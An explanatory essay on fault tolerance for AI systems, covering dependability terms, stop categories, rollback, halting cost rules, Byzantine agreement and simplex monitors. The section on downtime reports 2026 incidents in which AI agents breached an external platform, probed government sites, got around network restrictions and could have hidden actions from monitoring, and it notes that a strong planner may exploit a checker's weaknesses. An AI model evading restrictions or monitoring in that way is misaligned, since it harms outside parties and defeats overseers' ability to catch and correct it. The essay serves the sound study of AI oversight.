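# Fault tolerance in AI systems: stopping for repair or running through faults

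## What do "fault", "robustness" and "safe state" mean?

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to avoid failures after part of it has gone wrong. Engineers developed the subject for aircraft, telephone networks, nuclear plants and other systems whose breakdowns can kill people or be very expensive, and most of its vocabulary is older than modern AI. It now applies to the clusters of chips that train AI models, the trained models themselves, driverless taxis, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Someone has to decide whether each of these should respond to a fault by halting until it is repaired, continuing in a reduced form, or carrying on as normal. The best choice plausibly depends on whether the system has a safe condition to retreat to, whether anything detects the fault, how much harm or expense a stop would cause, and whether the work can resume afterwards.

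A warehouse robot that carries loads between shelves and packing stations can introduce most of the terms. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, classes such machines as industrial mobile robots, which find their own way around a site and use sensors to avoid obstacles. This robot uses a camera to judge distance. One afternoon the camera starts to misread, so that a shelf 1.6 metres away is measured as 2.4 metres away, and no warning light comes on.

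### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between "failure", "error" and "fault", which are interchangeable in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. If a loose screw lets the lens shift, the screw is the fault, the wrong distances in the robot's map are the error, and the failure occurs when the robot brakes too late and hits the shelf.

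*Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, labels the links of this chain activation, propagation and causation. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. The loose screw has no effect until the robot crosses a ramp and the jolt moves the lens, which activates the fault. The error then propagates as the software uses the wrong distances to build a wrong map, and the wrong map to set a wrong speed. Many errors propagate no further. New data may overwrite them, the system may never use that part of its state, or redundancy may catch them. If the robot turns off before the shelf, nobody learns that its map was wrong.

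The chain also repeats from one level to the next. A camera is itself a system, and its service is to supply distances. When it supplies wrong distances, it has failed, and that failure is a fault in the robot. The robot's collision is in turn a fault in the warehouse. So whether an event is a "fault" or a "failure" depends on which system is being described.

The slides attribute about 60 per cent of non-malicious failures in computer systems such as back-end servers to development faults, meaning mistakes in design and programming. They attribute only about 10 per cent to physical faults inside the machine, such as loose screws.

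The misreading camera is dangerous because nothing reports the problem. Avizienis and colleagues call an error latent until a message or signal indicates its presence, and they point out that the checking mechanism can itself go wrong, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of function. A fault that produces wrong results without any error signal is a silent fault. In the 2004 vocabulary, however, a "silent failure" means that a system delivers no output at all. A camera that goes dark is silent in that older sense, and this is easy to detect because the software can notice that the pictures have stopped. The misreading camera is harder to detect because it keeps sending numbers that look normal.

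### Outage and shutdown

At three o'clock a supervisor sees the robot scrape a shelf and switches it off. The robot has now been through both a service outage and a service shutdown, which Avizienis and colleagues (2004) distinguish. An outage is the period of incorrect service, or of none, that follows a failure, while a shutdown is an intentional halt by an authorised entity. A robot that has crashed may look identical from across the hall to one that has been shut down. A fleet-control program could also order the shutdown, because they count other systems among the administrators who may manage and repair a system.

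Controlled suspension is a narrower idea than shutdown. It is a deliberate, authorised halt that leaves the system in a known state, from which people can repair and restart it. Pulling out a robot's battery mid-turn shuts it down, but this is hardly a controlled suspension if the robot loses all record of where it is and which orders it has finished.

Four qualities of a system pull in different directions once stopping is an option. The 2004 definitions are short:

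- availability is readiness for correct service;
- reliability is continuity of correct service;
- safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs.

Availability and reliability are easy to confuse. A robot that freezes for ten seconds every hour is available 99.7 per cent of the time but unreliable. One that runs for eleven weeks and then spends a week in the workshop is far more reliable, though it is available only 92 per cent of the time. If a technician can swap the camera in five minutes, maintainability is high, and availability rises even though the camera breaks as often as before. Avizienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict. For example, a robot programmed to park whenever it is even slightly unsure of its distances would hurt nobody but would make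 very few deliveries.

### Safe states and the "fail-" words

Engineers use terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" to describe what a system does after a fault. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature on cars and found these terms used inconsistently. They cite 22 publications on automated driving that use such terms without defining them. Most of the publications that do give definitions agree that a "fail-operational" system keeps some function running. For some, that means full function indefinitely, and for others, a core function just long enough to reach a defined stopping condition. One white paper uses the term to mean only that no dangerous situation arises. Outside the car industry, they found two authors who use "fail-safe" to mean a system designed not to fail.

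They begin by defining a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safe state therefore still carries some risk, below a threshold that people accept. The robot need not be stationary, since a healthy robot driving normally is also in a safe state. Safety also depends on the robot's surroundings, so a robot that is safe parked in a charging bay may not be safe parked across a fire exit.

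Stolte and colleagues then sort behaviour by four criteria: whether a fault is present, whether the system keeps a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and how well. For a combination of faults *f*, the operability *o(f)* is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. The available performance *p*ₐ*(f)* is the performance the system can still achieve with those faults, and the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ is the performance expected of it without faults.

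| Regime | Condition | The robot with the misreading camera |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | drops the camera, steers by a laser scanner and delivers at normal speed |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ | goes on delivering, at a crawl and only in the wide aisles |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | gives up its deliveries, pulls into a marked bay and stays there |
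| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | drives on at full speed with the wrong distances |

The term "fail-stop" comes from the older computing literature and is not part of this scheme. A fail-stop component halts detectably when a fault occurs and gives no further output. Avizienis and colleagues define fail-stop systems a little more loosely, as those whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. A fail-stop camera would check itself against a known marker on the floor, find the mismatch, stop sending distances and report that it had stopped. The term describes output, not risk. If a robot is halfway up a ramp, its fail-stop motor controller may halt as designed and let the robot roll back down. The 2004 paper also defines "fail-safe" differently from the table. Its definition covers any system whose failures are all minor, so a robot that keeps working and occasionally scuffs a box could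 qualify. Stolte and colleagues use the word only for systems that give up their function.

The newer scheme labels a system with respect to particular faults, and Stolte and colleagues warn that a single uncovered combination invalidates a label for the system as a whole. Both points matter a good deal for AI systems. The warehouse robot may well be fail-safe for a camera that goes dark and fail-unsafe for a camera that misreads, because it stops only when the camera goes dark. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a brochure that calls the robot "fail-safe" without naming the faults.

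The label also depends on whether it describes a component or the whole system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. After a fault, one motor applies no torque, which makes that motor fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational, and if it can supply only part, the steering is fail-degraded. Similarly, the warehouse keeps running when one robot pulls into its bay and the others take over its orders.

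They acknowledge that their scheme treats faults as separate items that can be listed, and they doubt this is practicable in real complex systems. The camera example supports their doubt, because its distances may be off by 2 per cent on Monday and 50 per cent on Friday, with no obvious point in between where the fault starts.

### Three ways to stop a machine

"Stop" also has several meanings. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 has three stop categories, summarised in *Stop Categories* by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots. In category 0, the machine loses power at once. In category 1, it comes to an orderly halt under power and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to an orderly halt and the power stays on.

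A category 0 stop is uncontrolled, so it is not always the safest choice. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, which may take the arm off its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path until it stands still. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the fault lies in the safety-related parts of the control system. For some faults, category 0 is the only sensible choice, because a controlled stop needs a working controller.

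An arm bolted to the floor can usually lose power safely, but a loaded vehicle may not be able to. Automated Warehouse (2019), a paper on mobile robots, pointed out that cutting motor power may make a robot crash or tumble, so an emergency stop may have to be controlled by computer. Category 1 looks right for the misreading camera, because the motors and the controller are sound and slowing to a halt in a straight line takes little knowledge of distance.

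Sources seem to disagree about category 2 stops. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules them out for shutdowns in the event of danger. Yet OSHA describes them as a way to protect workers who step into a robot's space. The robot holds still with its drives powered while sensors monitor the stop, and any movement in the guarded area triggers an immediate stop. Work then resumes faster, and the electrical switches wear less. The two sources are consistent if wenglor means emergencies and OSHA means a routine, supervised pause.

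Stop categories do not specify who may restart the machine. In Omron's LD series of mobile robots, a person has to press a button before motor power returns after an emergency stop. After a protective stop, which the laser scanners trigger, power returns automatically after a 2-second delay. Automatic restart is suitable when a pedestrian has walked past, but it would be unsuitable for a broken camera, because the fault would still be there when power returned.

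### What counts as robust

Disciplines differ most over the word "robust", which people usually use when they want a system to withstand trouble. The standard definition of robustness in software engineering, which dates from 1990 at the latest, is the degree to which a system can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. Ladkin (2020) draws two consequences from this definition in *Robustness of software*, an article on how English courts had used the word. First, robustness comes in degrees, so it is better to ask how robust a system is than whether it is robust. Second, an invalid input differs from a mistaken one. In his example of a hospital database, a body temperature of −30°C is invalid because no living patient has it. If a nurse measures 38°C but types 36, the value is mistaken but still valid.

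The camera's reading of 2.4 metres is a mistaken value of this kind. A range check would have caught a reading of −3 metres, but it would accept 2.4 metres because that is an ordinary distance in a warehouse. NASA's software handbook recommends handling invalid data with such checks because a system that keeps operating and reacts appropriately can avoid hazardous responses. Ladkin notes that mature programming techniques can guarantee perfect robustness in the standard sense, but a robot built with them would still hit the shelf.

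In machine learning, robustness usually concerns accuracy when the inputs change. arc42, a site on software quality, quotes the standard ISO/IEC 25059, which defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so researchers pick particular changes, such as blur, poor light, a building absent from the training data, or patterns that an adversary has designed to mislead, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy on ordinary images. A model that still estimates distance to within a few centimetres in dim light is robust to dim light. Ladkin cites a similar notion from statistics, George Box's, in which a procedure is robust if its answers are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions. Ladkin rejects this notion for accounting systems, where £31.34 must never become roughly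 £30. It does suit a robot that has to miss a shelf, because an approximate distance is good enough for that.

In work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, "robustness" can also mean that a design still works when the system's own capability changes. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes three kinds. A design is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the system being too weak to find a way round it. One test is to imagine that the system really did maximise whatever it optimises for. A design is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the system being very capable, and robust to relative scale if no part has to be about as powerful as another. In Garrabrant's example of relative scale, one component proposes plans and another checks them for problems. If the proposer becomes much stronger, it may find plans that exploit the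 checker's weaknesses. The robot could have a milder version of this problem. If it gets a better route planner that learns from journey times, the planner may come to favour the aisles where the camera overstates the free space, because routes there look fast.

Now let the robot detect the mismatch, stop neatly and call for help. Has it been robust?

Under the software-engineering standard, whether a robot that halts on bad data is robust depends on the specification. If the designers specified a stop on bad data, stopping is correct functioning. If the program crashed with an error message, Ladkin would count that as a run-time error, which robust software avoids, even though the robot stops in both cases. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, includes a definition by Scott Jackson under which a robust system withstands external demands without degradation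 or loss of functionality. The halted robot fails to meet that definition, and so would one that slowed to a crawl. ATIS's *system robustness*, a telecommunications glossary entry, requires the system to continue to function despite faulty parts but allows its performance to drop until someone corrects them. The slowed robot meets this definition, but the halted one still doesn't. In a machine-learning test, the result depends on whether the tester scores "no answer" as wrong. Garrabrant would be content with the halt, since he wants a design to be robust "or at least fail gracefully", and thinks graceful failure is about the most one can hope for when a system scales down.

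So designers asked for "robust AI" might build a machine that never stops or one that stops safely. Anyone who requires robustness should specify which disturbance they mean and whether halting counts as a pass.

### Checkpoints, rollback and repair

A halt costs less if the work done so far survives it. *Recoverability* is the term in the quality standard *ISO 25010* for the degree to which a system can, after an interruption or a failure, recover the affected data and re-establish the desired state. The usual method has two halves. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and rollback is the return to that copy after a fault. (The alternative, rollforward, takes the system to a new state without the error. The robot might discard its map and build another from the laser scanner.)

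Suppose the robot saves its map, its position and its order list every ten minutes. At 14:07 a check shows that a shelf has apparently moved. Rolling back to 14:00 loses only seven minutes of work. But if the lens shifted at 13:42, the copies from 13:50 and 14:00 also contain wrong distances, and the robot has to go back to the copy from 13:40. The longer a fault goes undetected, the further back the system has to go, and a fault that stays silent long enough can leave errors in every saved copy. Rollback also can't undo what has happened outside the computer. It can't repair a dented shelf, and a restored order list may send the robot to fetch a pallet that it has already delivered.

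Rollback also doesn't remove the cause of an error. Avizienis and colleagues use this to diagnose faults. If the error returns after recovery, the fault is not intermittent. Many bugs in large programs are triggered only by a rare combination of conditions. Rolling back and running again is often enough for these, because the combination does not recur. A bug that the same inputs trigger every time will cause the error again, and so will a loose lens. The recovery mechanism also needs protection from faults. Ladkin gives the example of an operation that fails because a database is unavailable, when every procedure for recovering from the failure needs the same database. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

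Avizienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance by the participation of an external agent, such as a repairman, test equipment or a remote reload of software. They add that repair is itself a fault-tolerance activity if the system is taken to include both the machine and the people who repair it. When a warehouse robot halts, it stops delivering its service, but the warehouse as a whole tolerates the fault if it has other robots to take over the orders, a spare camera and a technician on call. The hardware of a deep-space probe has no such larger system around it, because nobody can reach it to make repairs, so a halt there may be final. The warehouse can tolerate the fault only as long as the technician can reach the robot and the robot does not resist repair. Writers on AI call this absence of resistance corrigibility.

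## How do you weigh the cost of a stop against the cost of a fault?

The warehouse can tolerate a faulty robot halting. Some computer engineers go further and argue that a part should halt at the first sign of trouble, even if it might have continued without harm, and that designers should focus on making the halt less disruptive. Whether they are right in a given case depends on how likely the fault is, how much damage it would do and how disruptive the halt would be.

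### The case for stopping early

A faulty processor can do almost anything, including sending wrong results to its neighbours or overwriting data they need, and no designer can prepare for every case. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building fault-tolerant systems from processors that halt detectably when they fail, so that the designer has to plan only for a missing processor.

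Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, adds that, besides halting detectably, a failed processor must leave part of its storage intact so that another processor can continue the task. Real processors meet neither requirement, so Schneider shows how to approximate both. To cover one failure, two processors run the same program and three more each hold a copy of the storage. If the first two try to store different values, the storage processors order both to halt, without having to determine which was wrong. The simplest layout uses five processors to do the work of one. The result is still an approximation, because enough failures can disable any finite set of checks.

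The comparison works only if the two processors fail independently. A bug in the program will make both store the same wrong value. Joe Armstrong, one of the designers of the programming language Erlang, wrote in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003) that replication deals with hardware errors, but that replicating faulty software doesn't help at all.

Armstrong's own approach to software has the slogan "let it crash". In the thesis that the post advertises, Armstrong (2003) uses "error" for a situation in which the programmer does not know what to do. His example is a program that translates the instruction "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, then encounters "jump", which its specification does not mention. Any number the programmer invented for "jump" would be a guess, and the rest of the system would treat it as correct. In Armstrong's approach,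 the programmer writes no code for this case and lets the process crash. A second process, the supervisor, monitors the first and handles the correction. The supervisor can run on another computer, so this also works when the first process's machine fails.

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) takes this to its limit for Internet services, proposing programs that have no orderly shutdown. They stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery procedure. Software has to survive crashes anyway, and recovery code that runs at every start gets far more use than code that runs only in emergencies. Crashing can also be faster. In the paper's informal test, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 seconds to restart after a crash, with no loss of important data. The proposed design also puts the off switch outside the component, so that stopping it does not rely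 on code that may have gone wrong.

Candea and Fox's design requires programs to keep all important data in separate stores, and most requests must be short and safe to repeat. They doubt that every application can meet these conditions, and they expect some loss of speed. A training run that lasts for weeks is very different from a short request, so how much work is lost by stopping it depends heavily on how often it saves a checkpoint.

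### What the restart experiments measured

In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) tested the idea on an auction site modelled on eBay, with 500 simulated users who browsed, bid and sold. They injected three faults, ten minutes apart, and compared restarting the whole server program with a microreboot, which restarts only the component that seems to be at fault.

| | Full restart | Microreboot |
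|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | 19 seconds | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds |
| Failed requests per recovery | 3,917 | 78 |
| Rest of the site during recovery | down | mostly working |
| Users' login sessions | lost | kept |

Microreboots cut failed requests by 98 per cent in one experiment, but the gain varies with the set-up. In *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, Candea and Fox measured a reduction of 65 per cent in another experiment on an auction site.

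False alarms are also tolerable when restarts cause few failed requests. Fifty microreboots cause about 3,900 failed requests, slightly fewer than one full restart. The site could therefore microreboot components 49 times unnecessarily for every real fault and still fail fewer requests than a site with a perfect detector and full restarts. Pausing to diagnose the problem was not worthwhile either. In one test, 102 requests failed during the first second of waiting, more than the average microreboot causes.

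The researchers chose the faults on advice from colleagues in industry because they could find no systematic study of faults in working systems of this type. Microreboots dealt with most of the faults but could not repair wrong data. When the researchers injected a plausible but incorrect value, such as by swapping two users' identity numbers, a restart often got the site running again, but someone still had to correct the database by hand.

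### Availability and the speed of repair

The standard formula for availability is

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

The mean time between failures (MTBF), which some engineers call the mean time to failure, is the average time a system runs before it fails. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until service returns, including the time to notice and diagnose the fault. A system that runs for 1,000 hours and then needs 10 hours of repair has an availability of 99.0 per cent. Engineers often count the nines in this figure, so 90 per cent is "one nine" and 99.9 per cent is "three nines". Five nines allow about five minutes of downtime a year.

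Availability depends only on the ratio of running time to repair time. Halving the repair time to 5 hours raises availability to 99.5 per cent, and so does doubling the running time to 2,000 hours. The operating-system maker QNX, in *Decreasing the MTTR* (2024), recommends faster recovery as the simpler and cheaper route. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), treats bugs, hardware faults and operators' mistakes as facts to cope with, and so concentrates on repair time.

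Candea and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 24 servers could undergo either 23 full restarts or 683 microreboots a year and still satisfy 99.9999 per cent of its requests. They think it is easier to write software that may fail almost twice a day than software that may fail only once a fortnight, which seems hard to dispute.

Preventing faults and repairing them faster can raise availability by the same amount, but availability measures only time in service, not the damage a fault does. A robot that injures someone and returns to service a minute later still has high availability. When a fault does its damage at once, preventing it is worth more than repairing it quickly.

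### A rule for halting

A decision about whether to halt has to include that damage. Suppose an alarm goes off. Halting costs an amount C, whether or not the fault is real. Running on costs nothing if the alarm is false, but if the fault is real it leads to a loss L that a halt would have averted. If p is the chance that the fault is real, the expected loss from running on is p × L, so the operator should halt if

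p × L > C

C includes idle time, lost work and the cost of the investigation. L includes only the harm that a halt can still prevent, so it shrinks if the alarm comes late. Candea and Fox reasoned similarly when they accepted restarting components that might be healthy, because leaving them running could be riskier.

The difficult part is estimating p, which is often much lower than people expect. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera is faulty in 1 hour out of 10,000. A self-check raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the faulty hours and a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the healthy ones. Over a million hours, the camera is faulty for 100, which produce 99 alarms. The other 999,900 hours produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so p is about 9 per cent, and halting is worthwhile only if L is more than about 11 times C.

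If a halt costs the warehouse £200, L has to exceed about £2,200 to justify stopping. The robot should keep going in an aisle where it can do at most £500 of damage to a shelf. It should stop where people walk about and the average loss might be £50,000, even though ten alarms out of eleven are false. If a spare robot takes over at once and reduces C to £20, it is worth halting to protect the shelf. A self-check with a tenth as many false alarms would raise p to about 50 per cent, and L would then only have to exceed about twice C.

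A robot that halts at every alarm stops about once every 910 hours. If each check and repair takes two hours, its availability is 910/912, or 99.8 per cent, and most of the lost time is spent on false alarms.

### How much downtime can dangerous uses of AI afford?

In *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the most dangerous and important uses of AI can tolerate moderate downtime, so their developers can accept more false alarms than a commercial service could.

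At the robot's rate of one halt every 910 hours, a target of 99.9 per cent allows about 55 minutes for each halt. That may be enough to restart a program, but it is hardly enough to find out why an AI agent tried to get round its restrictions. Lowering the target to 90 per cent allows about 100 hours, in which people could read the logs, reproduce the behaviour and test a repair.

Developers could also use the allowance for a more sensitive detector, but this may do little good. If each halt takes two hours, a 90 per cent target permits one every 18 hours. Suppose a detector that sensitive catches 99.9 per cent of faults instead of 99 per cent. Over a million hours it would add about 54,000 halts and catch about one more fault, so the extra halts are worthwhile only if L is some 60,000 times C. That ratio is far too high for a warehouse robot, though perhaps not for a system that could cause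 a catastrophe. In most other cases, longer investigation seems a better use of the time.

The obvious reply to Greenblatt is that a customer whose assistant is unavailable one day in ten can switch to another company's, and a developer that keeps halting may fall behind one that doesn't. Candea and colleagues cite eight seconds as a common threshold for users giving up on a web page. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thinks everyday tools should aim for four or five nines, but that research systems don't need them. This distinction answers the concern about losing customers, since nobody outside the company is waiting for an internal research run. It does much less to answer the concern about competitors, because AI developers compete on the speed of their research.

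OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a partial test. The company paused training in July, after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and again in September. The first pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the second 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). The pauses took up 25 of the 92 days from July to September, so availability for training its most advanced models was at most about 73 per cent, well short of one nine (90 per cent). Its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, while work on customer products continued.

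The halts were expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) that the company still expects to pause again. The same article quotes President Trump making the argument from competition, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

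So a leading developer can survive low uptime in its research. But both pauses followed incidents, when p was close to 1. Greenblatt's proposal requires halts on much weaker evidence, and an earlier alarm is a better test of that. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, and the on-call staff decided not to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The later breach does not prove that they judged the evidence badly. Still, an evaluation is usually easy to repeat, so even a small p would have justified a halt if they had foreseen how large L might be.

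Speed also matters, because a stop can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI's automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff halted the run two and a half hours after the alert.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each alarm as a single choice between halting and running on, but an operator can often wait for another reading. Suppose the robot's self-check raises a second alarm an hour after the first. If false alarms are independent of one another, p rises from 9 per cent to about 99 per cent, but if dirt on the floor marker caused the first false alarm, it will cause the second too, and p hardly changes. Waiting also gives a real fault another hour to do damage. Candea and colleagues used a fixed policy for repeated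 failures. Their software tried the smallest restart first, moved on to larger ones if the symptoms persisted, and called a human administrator if the same pattern of failures kept returning, because it might otherwise have gone on restarting components for ever.

The rule also simplifies C by treating it as a known value. In practice, stopping can itself be dangerous, as it is for a robot halfway up a ramp. Restarting carries risks too. Candea and Fox warn that users' repeated requests can overload a component while it is recovering and make it fail again, so they spread the requests out or hold back new ones until recovery is complete. An operator who expects such problems should add the expected harm to C, which makes halting harder to justify.

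Finally, the rule applies only after an alarm, and the robot's self-check misses one fault in a hundred, or about one per million hours of operation. That is negligible for a single robot, but a fleet of 1,000 would have an undetected fault about every six weeks, and each one could continue until its damage was noticed. The effectiveness of a system's mechanisms for handling errors and faults is called coverage, and Avižienis, Laprie and Randell describe its influence as "drastic" in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*. In AI systems, coverage may itself be under threat. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw.

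Some silent faults can be detected only by comparison with a sound copy. In the auction experiments, a detector caught a change to the amount of a bid only by sending the same request to a second copy of the site that was known to be sound. When an AI model's fault arose in training, there is no sound copy to compare it with, because every copy has the same fault.

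## How can a system keep working while one of its parts misbehaves?

Schneider's paired processors have to halt when they disagree, but a system with three copies of a part can use any answer that at least two of them give and keep running. Engineers call this masking because it hides the fault from users. The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early theory of it in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), where he asked how a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes made errors.

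### Voting among three

Suppose the warehouse robot has three distance sensors, and each is right with probability r, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three sensors are right, which has probability r³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). The sum is the reliability of the vote:

R = 3r² − 2r³

If r is 0.9, R is 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If r is 0.4, R is 0.352, and the robot would do better with one sensor. At r = 0.5, voting makes no difference. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a study that uses voting to classify speakers at council meetings, gives the general formula for any number of voters, known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Five sensors with r = 0.9 would be right 99.1 per cent of the time, and with enough of them the vote is almost certain to be right.

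The mechanism that counts the votes can also fail. With r = 0.9, three sensors are worse than one if the vote-counter works less than about 92.6 per cent of the time. Von Neumann assumed that the voting parts would err like any others, so he replicated them too. He found that a three-way vote can still limit errors if each voting part errs less than one time in six.

Masking also works for only a limited time. If sensors break at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, a set of three lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single sensor, because the vote fails once two have broken. Over a short shift, though, the set of three is much more likely to keep working than a single sensor. Masking is therefore most useful for covering the time until a technician arrives, and the robot should report any sensor that is outvoted.

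### Parts that send conflicting messages

A faulty part is easiest to tolerate when it simply stops responding. If the other parts can reliably detect this, f + 1 parts are enough to survive f faults, because at least one working part remains. If a faulty part sends wrong values but sends the same value to every recipient, the system needs 2f + 1 parts so that the working ones form a majority. The hardest fault to tolerate is a part that sends different values to different recipients, because the working parts may then count different votes and reach different results.

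*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares a system with misbehaving parts to a group of generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Engineers now call such faults Byzantine. Lamport and colleagues proved that agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

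Teaching slides from Imperial College London explain why three generals cannot cope with one traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who compare what they heard. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must obey the order to attack. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 did hear "retreat" and obeys it by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

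Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they act together. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each have two true reports and one false one. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds limit, because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander ordered.

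In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language-model agents can reach this kind of agreement. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. Even with no traitors, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The two models tested were small, and the larger succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs against 15.8 per cent for the smaller, so today's best models would probably do better. Mentioning in the prompt that traitors might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

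Real traitors reduced success further, but the groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. Running out of time is less dangerous than agreeing on a bad number if the group has a safe state to wait in, because a supervisor can see that the group has stalled.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports much better results. In networks of seven agents, where the classical limit is two traitors, teams working on school mathematics problems often tolerated more than two, and in some layouts six. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a sound agent can check arithmetic for itself instead of relying only on messages, as a lieutenant must.

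### A simple controller in reserve

Voting needs several parts that can do the same job, but a designer may have only one controller that drives the robot well. The simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, therefore pairs a complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally drives, and a monitor switches control to the simple one when danger is near.

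The monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if the simple controller will still be able to keep the robot safe at the next check, whatever the complex one does before then. It does not need to evaluate whether the complex controller's choices are good.

Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore hand over once an obstacle is 2.2 metres away. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so the monitor must hand over at 4.2 metres. If it still hands over at 2.2 metres, it can't guarantee that the robot will stop in time.

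The guarantee also fails if the monitor relies on the misreading camera. If the camera overstates every distance by 50%, the monitor will register 2.2 metres when the shelf is less than 1.5 metres away, and the robot will hit it at about 1 metre per second. The monitor needs its own sensor, such as the laser scanner.

Simplex works well where engineers can calculate the last point at which a simple controller can still prevent failure, as they can for braking. It is harder to apply to a software agent that can delete a file or send a payment, because a single action may take the system from a safe state to one that no simple controller can repair.

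### Do separately made parts fail separately?

Voting brings its full benefit only if the parts fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer, on the assumption that different people make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running a million tests on each of 27 versions of one program. Many versions failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson, as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the problem they had set.

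The result annoyed some supporters of the method, and the two researchers later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made the more general objection that, at the reliability that life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently.

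Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version independently fails on half of those, and no version fails on anything else. Each version then has an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If failures were independent across all inputs, a three-way vote would reduce this to about 0.0075 per cent. But voting makes no difference when each version has a 50 per cent chance of failing, as it does on the hard inputs, so three programs have the same 0.5 per cent error rate as one.

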